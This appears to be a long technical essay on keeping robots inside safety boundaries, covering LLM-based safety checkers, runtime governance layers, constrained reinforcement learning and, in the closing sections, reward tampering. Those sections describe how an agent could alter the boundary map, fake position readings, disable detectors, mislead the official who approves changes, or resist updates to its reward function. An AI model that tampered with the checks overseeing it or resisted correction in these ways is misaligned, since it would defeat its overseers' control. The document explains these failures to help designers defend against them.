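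The real robot, a small wheeled Clearpath Jackal, was tested on only 35 harmful prompts, five versions of each of the seven behaviours. Even if all 35 were independent, a checker that failed 8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of handling them all correctly. The result is compatible with the 2.3% from simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues note that they could make the simulated scenes harder.

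Without any checker, the planner carried out only 1.3% of the harmful requests in simulation when the attackers stated them plainly. So chatbot training carries over to such requests, a partial exception to the argument in Science Robotics. Several people worked on both papers, including Robey, Ravichandran and Pappas.

The two systems also differ in who approves the rules. An expert can approve "stay out of the nursery" once, because the rule rarely changes. RoboGuard generates new rules while the robot works. In one test on the Jackal, it allowed the robot to explore because the map contained no people, then added a rule against approaching a person once the mapping software found one. No expert could check each new rule in time, so the operator has to choose between rules that a person has verified and rules that change with the scene.

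### Rules that require judgement

RoboGuard's rule about harm leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. In Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV study, Sermanet and colleagues tested written rule sets of many lengths, which they call constitutions. A model judged whether an instruction broke the rules in a given scene, and they compared its answers with human judgements.

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 83.6% of the time without a constitution and 87.7% with the best one. The difference was much larger when Sermanet and colleagues reversed the model's sense of good and bad. Agreement then fell to 33.6% without a constitution and 80.9% with the best one. The comparison somewhat favours the constitutions, because the model answered a vaguer question when it had none. Still, written rules seem to help most when the model's own judgement is unreliable.

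Specific rules should be the most robust. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a boundary rule, "Do not exit the fenced area". A model can tell whether an instruction breaks that rule without judging what is good. But the best constitution, a long list of specific rules, ran to about 300,000 characters, which is too long for most people to review. Models can also apply rules too literally. In a live demonstration, the checker flagged cutting a banana because one rule protected fragile items.

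Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, instead trained small models as separate safety checkers. Each checker takes a camera image and a proposed action and classifies the combination as safe or dangerous. Watering a plant, for example, is normally harmless but becomes dangerous if a power strip is directly below it. The researchers trained the checkers on 15,100 generated examples and tested them on 329 photographs of real homes and laboratories.

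Their larger model classified 54.3% of the photographs correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model they tested, got 58.4% right. Guessing would be right about half the time. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the same test. Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It flagged 83.3% of the harmless cases as dangerous. A robot that stopped at every warning would leave most of its work undone, and its owner would probably switch the checker off.

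In a simulated home, Gemini caught 88.2% of the dangerous steps, but only 22.2% of its warnings were correct. Choi and colleagues' models raised fewer false alarms there but missed more dangers. The researchers didn't test any of this on a physical robot.

These results are compatible with RoboGuard's because the tasks are different. RoboGuard mostly had to stop flagrant harm on a map that already labelled people and hazards. With the photographs, the model had to find the hazard itself and work out whether one ordinary action would set it off. An operator can therefore expect a robot to follow "don't enter the construction area" much more reliably than "don't do anything dangerous".

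### Checking after the robot starts

A checker that approves a plan in advance can't respond to later changes, such as a child running into a corridor that was empty when the route was approved. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a runtime governance layer, which supervises the robot before and during each action. The layer checks whether the robot is authorised to use a skill in that setting, compares the action with written policies, monitors its progress, and can interrupt it, undo steps or hand control to a person. The policies are kept separate from the agent, so an operator can change them without retraining it.

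In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Other checkers, including one modelled on RoboGuard, were equally good at filtering actions in advance, but they detected none of the violations that resulted when conditions changed during an action. Qin and colleagues' layer detected 61.3% of these violations and cut the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. That is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still far too high if the layer is the child's only protection from the robot.

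Timing errors also limit this kind of supervision. Jindal and colleagues tested models on generated videos of accidents, asking for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by about 0.75 s on average. A robot moving at 1 m/s covers 75 cm in that time, which is another reason to leave emergency stops to a faster and simpler device.

### Where the checker can fail

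RoboGuard mathematically guarantees that any plan it passes satisfies the rule it wrote, but not that the rule is the right one. If the mapping software labels the nursery as a spare room, the model may write no rule for it, and the plan will pass even though the check works correctly. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly wrong map would cause safety failures and that fixing this requires safeguards on perception. A camera also can't show what is outside its view, such as a lit stove just out of frame, an example given by Choi and colleagues.

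Even with a correct map, RoboGuard sometimes failed to write a needed rule because its model didn't identify a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool. It failed much less often when the model reasoned step by step before writing the rules. In the office maps, removing that step raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

The checker may also share the planner's errors. In RoboGuard's tests, both used GPT-4o and the same map. As with a pair of position sensors, a second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Using a different model for the checker would help with reasoning errors, but only a separate sensor or a second map would help with errors in the map. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a physically separate "safety brain" that gates every command, and they stress that it needs trustworthy camera input.

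Checking plans also doesn't cover the movements that a vision-language-action model chooses. A checker can approve "take the pan to the table", but a limit on the pan's route would have to apply to the motor commands. Choi and colleagues say their checker doesn't extend to that level of control.

Google DeepMind combines semantic, physical and operational safeguards and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. This works only if the safeguards fail in different situations. For example, a speed limit in the motor controller still works when the language model misreads the scene. In its July 2026 model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its reasoning model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

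According to Parada, the company's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, points out that such a test doesn't determine what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site. A model could pass the test and still steer a robot into the nursery because nobody had told it the room was off limits.

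## Training the agent to stay inside with penalties

Filters and checkers correct a command after the agent has chosen it. Training can instead change what the agent chooses, so that a yard robot turns back from the gate without anything stopping it. The simplest method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each crossing:

r′ = r − λc

Here r is the reward for removing debris, c is 1 at a step where the system records a crossing and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

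### Sizing the penalty

Suppose a shortcut through the gate earns the agent 10 points, the cameras record one crossing in five, and each recorded crossing loses the agent λ points. The expected penalty is λ/5, so λ must exceed 50. The operator has to use the detection rate at the worst-covered spot, because an agent learning by trial and error will find that leaving there raises its score. If the cameras record only one crossing in fifty behind the metal shed, λ must exceed 500. The agent may also lower the detection rate by altering whatever triggers the penalty.

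Delay weakens a penalty too. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a penalty 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value. If a robot collects its 10 points as soon as it leaves, but a camera records it only when it comes back in 100 steps later, λ must exceed 10 / (0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 137. The discount makes no difference if the gain and the penalty arrive together, so detecting crossings at the line itself helps.

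The operator also has to decide how to penalize a crossing. If the robot is penalized only once, as it leaves, it has no further reason to come back. A penalty for every step outside gives it a reason to return quickly but does little to discourage brief crossings. Ending the episode at the first crossing works if the robot would otherwise have kept earning points. It backfires if the robot loses a point for every step until it finishes the job, because crossing the line then stops the losses.

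### When the robot learns to park

If the penalty is too large, the robot scores higher by avoiding useful work. Suppose a trip to collect debris beside the fence earns 3 points, and a half-trained robot accidentally crosses the line on one trip in ten. If one crossing in five is recorded and λ = 137, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 × 137 = 2.7 points per trip, so the robot still gains slightly by going. With λ = 200, the expected penalty is 4 points, and the robot does better by standing still. It then gets no practice, so it never becomes skilled enough to gain points from the trips.

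*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports both failures in a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay in a region too narrow for that circle. No wall marked the boundary, so the robot could learn about it only through the cost of crossing it. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward and incurred very high costs, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

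The right penalty size also varies a lot between tasks. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) tuned a fixed penalty separately for six simulated tasks, and the best values ranged from 20 to 3,000. They kept this simple method in their comparison because it worked surprisingly well once tuned. But tuning means repeating the whole training run with different penalties, and whenever the penalty is too small, the robot learns to cross the boundary freely. Those crossings are harmless in a simulator but could endanger people if the robot is trained in a yard beside a pavement.

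### Setting a budget instead of a price

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the operator specify how many crossings are acceptable instead of what each one costs. The agent maximises its expected reward subject to

expected cost per episode ≤ d

where the cost might be the number of recorded crossings and d is the budget. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two apart because nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. A rule such as "don't hit people" also stays the same when the robot's task changes, so they expect a separate cost function to carry over to new tasks more easily than a reward that mixes the two.

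The usual way to solve the problem still uses a penalty, but an automatic one. The penalty λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest round, and α sets how fast the multiplier changes. The multiplier rises while the agent is over its budget and falls while it is under, so an agent under budget can take more risks for reward.

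Suppose that the robot gains 10 points by leaving the yard, the cameras record every crossing, d is 0.1 and α is 5. An untrained robot that crosses 0.9 times per episode raises the multiplier by 4 each round. After three rounds the multiplier reaches 12, which is more than the robot gains by leaving. If crossings then drop to 0.02 per episode, the multiplier falls by 0.4 each round. Six rounds later it is back below 10, and the robot starts leaving again. Real policies change more gradually, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's known weaknesses.

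The multiplier can also adjust too slowly. In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that a robot trained this way roughly kept to its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round of training. Its violations then rose sharply, because running increased the reward for crossing faster than the multiplier could raise the penalty. This could happen to any agent that keeps learning after deployment.

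### What an average limit permits

The word "expected" in the constraint means an average over many episodes. If the yard robots complete 200 episodes a day, a budget of 0.1 crossings per episode permits 20 crossings a day. Those crossings could occur in 20 different episodes, or one robot could make all 20 in a single afternoon. If the cameras record only one crossing in five, the robots can cross 100 times a day and still appear within budget.

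Many algorithms discount costs as they do rewards, which loosens the limit further. With a discount of 0.99, a crossing at step 500 counts as 0.0066 of a crossing. A robot could cross about fifteen times around step 500 of every episode and stay within a discounted budget of 0.1. For a boundary, the operator should therefore add up costs without a discount, as Ray and colleagues do.

They also describe other kinds of limit that researchers have used. Applied to the yard, these permit very different numbers of crossings:

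| Kind of limit | Example | Crossings permitted in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | At most 0.1 crossings per episode | About 20 |
| Probability of exceeding a total | At most 1% of episodes contain any crossing | Any number, but in about 2 episodes |
| Average over the worst cases | The worst 5% of episodes average at most 0.5 crossings | About 5 |
| Separate limit for every situation | At most a 0.1% chance of crossing at any step | Up to 200, if episodes last 1,000 steps |
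| Absolute | No crossing | 0 |

In principle, setting d to zero rules out all crossings, because C can't be negative and so averages zero only if no episode contains a crossing. But the multiplier can then never fall, because C − d is never below zero. Each slip or false alarm raises it permanently, until the robot stops moving. In practice, designers set d above zero and accept the crossings this allows.

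An average limit suits harms that add up gradually, such as wear on the grass verge. It works poorly for a boundary with pedestrians behind it, where the first crossing may kill someone.

### Learning a line by crossing it

An agent that learns about a boundary only from penalties has to cross it to find out where it is. It has to cross more than once, because it must learn what happens at many places, speeds and angles. Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error without unacceptable events. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tests for this problem, gives the example of a driverless car that learns to avoid crashes without ever having one.

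Standard methods are far from that goal. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms which learn only from their latest experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. Their tests allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so an agent that stayed exactly at this limit throughout training would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps.

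The operator of the yard could avoid most of the danger by training the robots against a practice line 15 m inside the fence. This leaves them an area of 70 m by 30 m to work in, and crossing the line harms nobody. It works only if the policy receives its distance to the line as an input. A policy that has memorised the line's coordinates will keep avoiding the practice line after the operator moves the boundary out to the fence, and will not have learned to avoid the fence itself.

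### Early results in simulation

Achiam and colleagues tried to keep the agent within its cost limit during training as well as afterwards. Before each update, their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), estimates how changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the most reward that keeps the estimated cost within the limit, rather than relying on a multiplier that takes time to adjust. CPO permits only small changes because the estimates get worse further from the current policy.

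They proved that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ caps the size of the update, γ is the discount and ε is the largest expected rise or fall in long-run cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any situation. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.01 would allow the cost to exceed the limit by 14. The practical algorithm also approximates the update that the proof covers.

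Constrained policy optimization nevertheless did well in the 2017 tests. It kept the simplest agents, simulated points, almost exactly at the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety factor that penalized the agent for being likely to enter an unsafe state soon, as well as for being in one, so that it learned to keep a margin inside the boundary.

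Two years later, the OpenAI comparison reversed the ranking. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested the algorithms in 18 simulated environments. A point-like robot, a wheeled one and a four-legged one had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. Some hazards were circles on the floor that the robot could physically enter, much like forbidden zones in a geofence. The layout changed every episode so the robots couldn't memorise a safe route.

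CPO earned 78% of the reward of an agent trained without constraints, but its cost above the limit was still 59% of that agent's. The two multiplier methods cut this excess to about 2% or 3% but earned only 24% and 33% of the reward. Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety factor from 2017 and attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors that matter more in harder environments.

With the four-legged robot, the multiplier methods earned 0% and 5% of the unconstrained reward. The robot could learn to walk without constraints, and simpler robots could learn to respect constraints, but the algorithms did poorly at training both behaviors at once. The self-adjusting penalty therefore led to the same failure as before, a robot that stays parked.

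### Keeping a real robot in its training area

*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes training Minitaur, a 7 kg four-legged robot, in a 5 m by 2 m area without first training it in simulation. The researchers had to keep the robot inside this area because a robot that learns to walk forwards would soon leave the laboratory.

Ha and colleagues kept the robot inside the area mainly by choosing what it practised. Before each episode, a scheduler had the robot practise walking forwards if the centre of the area was ahead of it, or backwards if the centre was behind it. The software also ended an episode early if the robot was near the edge and heading towards it. The learning algorithm still counted the reward the robot could have expected if it had kept going, so stopping early wasn't treated as a failure and the robot never had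 to learn to avoid the edge.

The robot learned to walk in both directions in about an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no human intervention, and in the third, people had to free the robot from a corner twice. An earlier system had needed hundreds of interventions in a single run. On a soft mattress and on doormats, where the areas were smaller, the new system still needed 20 to 30 manual resets. In separate simulations, a robot trained with the method left the area only 5% to 10% as many times as one that practised a single task.

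This success provides little evidence about penalties, because Ha and colleagues used a constraint only to reduce falls, by limiting how far the robot's body tilted. In simulation, a multiplier cut falls during training from over 100 to about 40. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it took repeated runs, which Ha and colleagues considered infeasible on a real robot.

Their scheduling trick is worth copying wherever the task allows it, because a robot has little reason to cross a boundary if its reward always lies towards the middle. The yard's operator could send robots near the fence only for jobs that lead them back inside. Robots that earn reward for collecting debris just beyond the gate would still have a reason to leave, so the operator should also stop rewarding them for debris from outside.

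### Learning from recorded crossings

Thananjeyan and colleagues give the agent two policies, a task policy that pursues the reward and a recovery policy that tries to get the robot out of danger. A separate network, called a safety critic, estimates how likely the robot is to violate a constraint if it takes the proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

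The critic needs examples of violations, so the researchers supplied them in advance. For the navigation tasks, they steered the robot into the nearest obstacle. In the test on a physical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. The method reduces uncontrolled crossings by having people stage controlled ones, which is worthwhile if the operator can do so harmlessly, for instance at a practice boundary.

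Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations during learning. In simulation, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In one simple navigation task it had no violations during learning, though it had already learned from hundreds of recorded ones. On a physical surgical research arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was three times that of the next best method. A further test on the arm replaced the obstacles with an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, much like a geofence. The method again had more successes and fewer violations than the alternatives.

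The remaining violations had different causes. In several of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot couldn't escape it. On the physical arm, every violation in the obstacle test happened while the task policy was in control, which suggests that the critic had failed to detect the danger. An earlier warning would help with violations like those in simulation, and a person could take over, but neither helps if the critic doesn't detect the danger.

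The split also affects what the task policy learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues train it as if its proposed action had led to whatever happened next, even when the recovery policy had overridden that action. Without this, the task policy rarely succeeded at its task. But a policy trained this way may learn that heading for the edge is harmless because the recovery policy always pulls it back, so an operator can't assume it would stay inside without the recovery policy.

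### Robot models trained under a budget

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a safety budget to a vision-language-action model. They took a model that had learned by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning in simulated homes, drawing on 150,000 generated interiors.

The homes contained hazards such as tight corners, fragile objects and knives balanced on table edges. Some equipment, such as a lit stove, was off limits entirely. Each recorded violation cost one point. The budget was 20% of the cost that a model trained only for task success ended up with, and a multiplier enforced it. The results below compare the average cost per episode, with the success rate in brackets:

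| Task | Trained for task success only | Fixed penalty | Budget and multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 12.4 (82.2%) | 4.8 (75.0%) | 1.9 (86.5%) |
| Pick up an object | 7.1 (91.2%) | 7.5 (91.8%) | 0.4 (92.8%) |
| Find and fetch an object | 43.4 (60.5%) | 18.2 (45.0%) | 8.1 (63.7%) |

Across the three tasks, the budget cut penalties by 84% without reducing success. This is a big improvement on 2019, when the multiplier methods gave up most of the reward. It probably helps to start with a model that has already learned the task by imitation, because it is less likely to end up standing still than a robot that must learn to walk and to be careful at the same time.

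The method was set to keep violations within a budget, and it didn't eliminate them. For the object-finding task, the budget was 20% of the comparison model's violations, or about 2.3 per episode, and the trained model averaged 1.9. At 200 episodes a day, that is about 370 violations. A budget of 10% reduced violations further but may have slightly reduced success.

Tayal and Nambi criticise the reliance on averages and replace the running total of costs with a question about the worst moment ahead. Let ℓ be the robot's safety margin, positive when it is safe and negative during a violation. Their critic estimates

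V(s) = max over policies of min over time of γᵗℓ(sₜ)

V(s) is the smallest discounted margin the robot will have from state s onwards if it acts as safely as it can. A yard robot driving at 3 m/s towards a fence 2 m away hasn't crossed it yet, so its recorded penalty is zero. But it needs 3 m to brake, so V is already negative. A shield calculates this from a known model of the robot, whereas this critic learns it from experience.

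During training, the policy learns only from the task reward in states the critic rates as safe. In other states, it learns only to return to safety. The robot therefore receives no penalty for working well inside the boundary, which removes one reason for it to stay still. When Tayal and Nambi instead used the same critic to set an ordinary penalty in a navigation test, the success rate fell from 54% to 33% and the safety cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

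The researchers tested the method, ShieldVLA, in five simulated environments and report 57% lower costs than SafeVLA on average. That average appears to use a cost of zero for the simplest environment, which is the figure in their text, but their results table and repeated runs give 1.3. Using 1.3 lowers the average reduction to 47%. Costs in the other four environments ranged from 1.4 to 6.9 per episode.

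Their definition of success is stricter than Zhang and colleagues', because an episode counts only if the robot reaches its goal without any violations. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes and ShieldVLA in 68%, so even the better method failed or broke a safety rule in about a third of episodes.

### New settings and real robots

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, lighting and materials in their simulated homes to test whether the agent would remain cautious. New colours alone raised the average cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 3.1, and of picking one up from 0.4 to 1.8. The average for fetching rose from 9.0 in this set of results to 15.3. According to the paper, training had eliminated episodes with a cost above 10 in the original homes, but an average of 15.3 means that some episodes exceeded 10 with the new colours.

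The safety-trained model kept much of its advantage when its task was impossible. It averaged 2.2 violations, versus 71.7 for the model trained only for task success, which kept colliding with things as it searched. This is encouraging for containment, because a robot that can't finish its job inside the boundary has the most to gain from leaving.

ShieldVLA also held up fairly well. New colours and lighting together raised its cost from 6.9 to 10.7 in one navigation environment but lowered it from 1.4 to 0.8 in another. By Tayal and Nambi's account, the critic only shapes training and the finished policy runs without it, so their suggestion that the critic becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes can't directly explain these results. The policy may have learned some of the same caution, but the tests don't show this.

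The situations covered in training seem to matter as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained their model in simple one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, slightly worse than with a fixed penalty. An operator should therefore train yard robots on open gates, wet ground and debris just beyond the line, as well as on ordinary work.

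There is much less evidence from physical robots. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy in simulation, then ran it on a pair of real arms. They report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no violation counts. Tayal and Nambi haven't yet tested their method on a physical robot, and they note that it needs plenty of experience near the boundary, which is hard to get where unsafe events are rare. According to *VLA-Stem* (2026), recent reinforcement learning for robot models, such as π*0.6, still mainly optimises for completing the task.

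*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that trials on physical robots are expensive and that a mistake during them has different kinds of consequences from a bad sentence written by a language model. The robot can instead make its mistakes in a learned simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot model on safety costs predicted by a video world model, a network that generates what the camera would see after a given action. This lets the robot model cross a boundary in simulation and learn from the penalty. But the world model has to predict crossings correctly, and it may do so badly if its training videos contain few of them.

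A policy that still crosses the boundary occasionally can be useful behind an enforcement layer. *VLSA* (2025) argues for adding such a layer because training alone provides no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot is running. Suppose untrained yard robots try to leave 100 times a day, and the layer fails to stop one attempt in 10,000. A robot would get out about once every 100 days. If training cuts the attempts to 10 a day, a robot would get out about once every 1,000 days, assuming the remaining attempts are no more likely than before to get past the layer. But if the robots earn more reward wherever the layer fails, training may have removed only the attempts that the layer would have stopped anyway.

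## When the agent gains by changing what counts as the boundary

A boundary penalty applies when the system records a crossing, and that record depends on more than the robot's true position. An agent that maximises its reward can therefore avoid the penalty either by staying in the yard or by changing something before it leaves so that the system records no crossing.

### What the record depends on

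In the yard, the record depends on a map file that holds the line, a signal that reports each robot's position, a list of the machines that the rule covers, and an official who can grant extensions. A change to any of these can remove the penalty while the robot goes where it likes:

| Part of the definition | Change that removes the penalty | What the log then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Map file | The line moves out to take in the pavement | A robot at work inside the yard |
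| Position signal | The reported position stays inside while the robot leaves | A robot standing near the gate |
| List of covered machines | The robot drops off the list, or an unlisted machine does the work outside | Nothing |
| Official | The official approves a larger area after a misleading report | An authorised trip |

A change the robot obtains through the official is probably the hardest to detect, because it is properly documented. The robot doesn't have to report anything false. If it reports debris on the pavement every day but never mentions the pedestrians, the official may well extend the area. The robot could learn this habit by trial and error, without any plan to deceive.

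Maps and position signals also go wrong by accident, but accidental errors should favour the robot only about half the time. If the last 20 errors all placed a robot further inside the yard than it really was, the chance of that happening by luck is about one in a million. The operator would still have to rule out a cause such as the metal shed, which could shift every reading in the same direction.

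### Why a larger penalty doesn't help

Suppose a robot earns 6 points by working inside the yard and 10 by working outside. A recorded crossing costs 20 points, and altering the record costs 1 point in lost time. The robot can then choose between three plans:

| Plan | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 200 | Penalty of 20 and a second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cross openly | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 200 = −190 | −10 |
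| Alter the record, then cross | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 − 10 = −1 |

With a penalty of 20, altering the record is the best plan. Raising the penalty to 200 doesn't change this, because a robot that has altered the record never receives it. A second detector that catches half of the alterations and applies the same penalty of 20 is more effective. The expected penalty for altering the record is then 10, which reduces the value of doing so to −1.

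The second detector only needs to catch more than 15% of alterations to make staying inside the best plan, or more than 1.5% if the penalty is 200. A larger penalty helps, but only if something can detect the alterations.

The detector must be out of the robot's reach. If the robot loses only one more point by disabling it, altering the record is worth 8 and is again the best plan. Each further detector of this kind takes off one more point, so the operator would need four of them to make staying inside the better choice. A more capable robot might also lose less than a point for each one it disables. A single camera on a neighbour's building, with recordings that go to somebody who doesn't run the robots, would probably be more effective than all four.

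### Which variables an agent has a reason to influence

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, developed a way to read such incentives off a diagram. The diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, for the relevant parts of the world and for the reward, and arrows that show what can affect what. The agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to the reward. The yard has at least two such paths:

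action → robot's position → recorded crossing → reward

action → map file → recorded crossing → reward

The operator wants the robot to avoid the penalty by staying inside the boundary. The robot could also avoid it by changing the map file that defines the boundary, whenever any of its actions can affect that file, either directly or through a person.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies these diagrams to reward tampering, which is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a score, from tampering with the information that program receives. In the yard, the map and the list of machines are part of the reward function, and the position signal is an input. Misleading the official tampers with the reward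 function through the people who update it.

Their main example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on special squares that change what earns reward. An ordinary reward-maximising agent gets the most reward by making both rocks and diamonds count, then collecting them all.

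A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The operator can still use it as a checklist of ways the robots could affect the map. If the robots' network accounts can't write to the map server, the direct arrow to the map disappears, but the path through a technician who acts on the robots' reports remains.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

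Penalising each kind of alteration after an operator discovers it tends to fail repeatedly, according to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. If an agent's best plan is X and the designers penalise X, its next plan is likely to be whatever most resembles X without triggering the penalty. In Arbital's example, designers ask an AI to make people happy, then forbid it to give them heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that is not on any list, then to paying people to administer the drugs. Each correction appears to work until the AI becomes capable enough to consider more options.

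The same could happen in the yard. If the operator penalises robots for editing the map, a robot may gain by getting a technician to edit it. If the operator penalises that too, the robot may gain by working outside the boundary whenever the map happens to be out of date.

The argument applies only if the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or searches for plans in some similar way. The designers must also be unable to state exactly what they value, and the setting must be too complicated for them to list every plan close to the forbidden one. Arbital contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where designers who forbid the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose.

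A rule against leaving a rectangle covers every place outside it, because two coordinates describe any place on the ground. But the record of a crossing can go wrong through software, radio, hardware or people, and nobody can list all the ways. Loopholes are therefore a much greater concern in the system that records crossings than in the boundary itself.

In a comment on the Arbital entry, a reader called Paul agrees that an AI built to maximise something, with ad hoc penalties for the bad solutions, would be "totally doomed", so he expects sensible developers to build something else. The reply is that advanced agents will probably end up maximising over a rich set of options anyway. Boundary penalties are some evidence against Paul's optimism, because researchers have trained robots with such penalties added to the objective. But those robots were much less capable than the systems he and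 Arbital had in mind.

Arbital's remedy is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. The operator could restrict the robots' radios to three messages, few enough for someone to check: position, battery level and a request for a person to come. But a robot then couldn't describe a hazard nobody foresaw, so a person would have to walk over and look.

### Judging plans by the boundary as first drawn

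Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should score all its plans with its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. Under this rule, a robot that considers moving the boundary and then leaving still counts the trip as a crossing, because it judges the trip by the current map. The plan is worth 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so the robot stays inside.

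This can also make the robot resist legitimate changes. Suppose the operator intends to close a strip beside the pavement tomorrow. If the robot scores its plans by today's map but realises that tomorrow's map will govern its later actions, it expects to lose the debris in that strip and so has a reason to prevent the update. In the grid world, this kind of agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

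Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as if its current reward function will keep determining its actions, even if that function later changes. Such an agent has no reason to cause an update or to prevent one. In the grid world, it collects diamonds as intended. This variant seems better suited to a boundary that people will need to move, while an agent that protects its reward function guards better against accidental changes.

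Both versions assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A yard map may well not be private. If all the robots read the same file, one of them could redraw it so that the others keep away from the richest heap. That robot would then collect more debris without leaving the yard, and would gain even when scored on the map as it was before the change. The operator can avoid this by giving the reward function its own copy of the map, which no other machine reads.

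### When the position reading is false

Even with the original map, a robot can cross the boundary undetected if its reported position is wrong and still falls inside the line. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical driverless car that finds a bug in its satellite receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving.

An agent that shares its sensors with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them for its work. It has no such reason if the reward function uses separate sensors. A yard robot that blinds its laser scanner can't find debris, but it loses nothing if a camera on the fence stops working. This conflicts with the usual advice to make the boundary sensor independent of the robot. Independence still seems worthwhile because it protects against shared faults, but mounting the camera where no robot can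 touch it then becomes more important.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a possible remedy, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's own estimate of the world instead of from the raw reading. A car that exploited the bug would still need to know where it was to drive, so its internal estimate would show that it hadn't arrived. The reward function must interpret that estimate correctly, which is easy if the robot stores its position as coordinates, but hard if a large network turns camera images directly into movements and has no labelled position inside it.

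The reward function could also use the robot's whole history, for instance by comparing each reported position with the wheel counters. Everitt and colleagues prove that a history-based reward function can avoid the problem whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the reward function in their proof rewards only that policy, and an engineer who knew the policy could program it directly. They acknowledge that the solution is perhaps impractical.

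### When a person can move the line

The official's decisions need different treatment because the robots are supposed to obey them. Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways to let an agent learn from people without giving it a reason to manipulate what they say.

The robot can treat each of the official's decisions as evidence of where people want the boundary. If the official extends the boundary after a misleading report, that decision is poor evidence, so the robot gains nothing from it. But the designer has to specify how the robot should interpret the official's decisions, and a mistake there could lead the robot to dismiss a genuine order as uninformative.

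Alternatively, the robot can use the boundary the official would have set if the robot had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as staying parked. Persuading the official then has no effect on the robot's score. But suppose the robot knocks a hole in the fence and the official closes that corner of the yard. The official would not have closed the corner if the robot had stayed parked, because the fence would still be intact, so the robot may ignore the closure. The operator would need a stop command that works regardless of how the robot calculates the boundary.

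Both methods also leave the agent with a reason to find out what people want. This is mostly useful but can go too far, as with Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They suggest combining these methods with the variant of current-RF optimisation in which the agent neither causes nor resists updates, so that people can still replace the learning process if it causes trouble.

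### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more general remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They then train the agent to ignore any benefits its actions produce through the delicate part.

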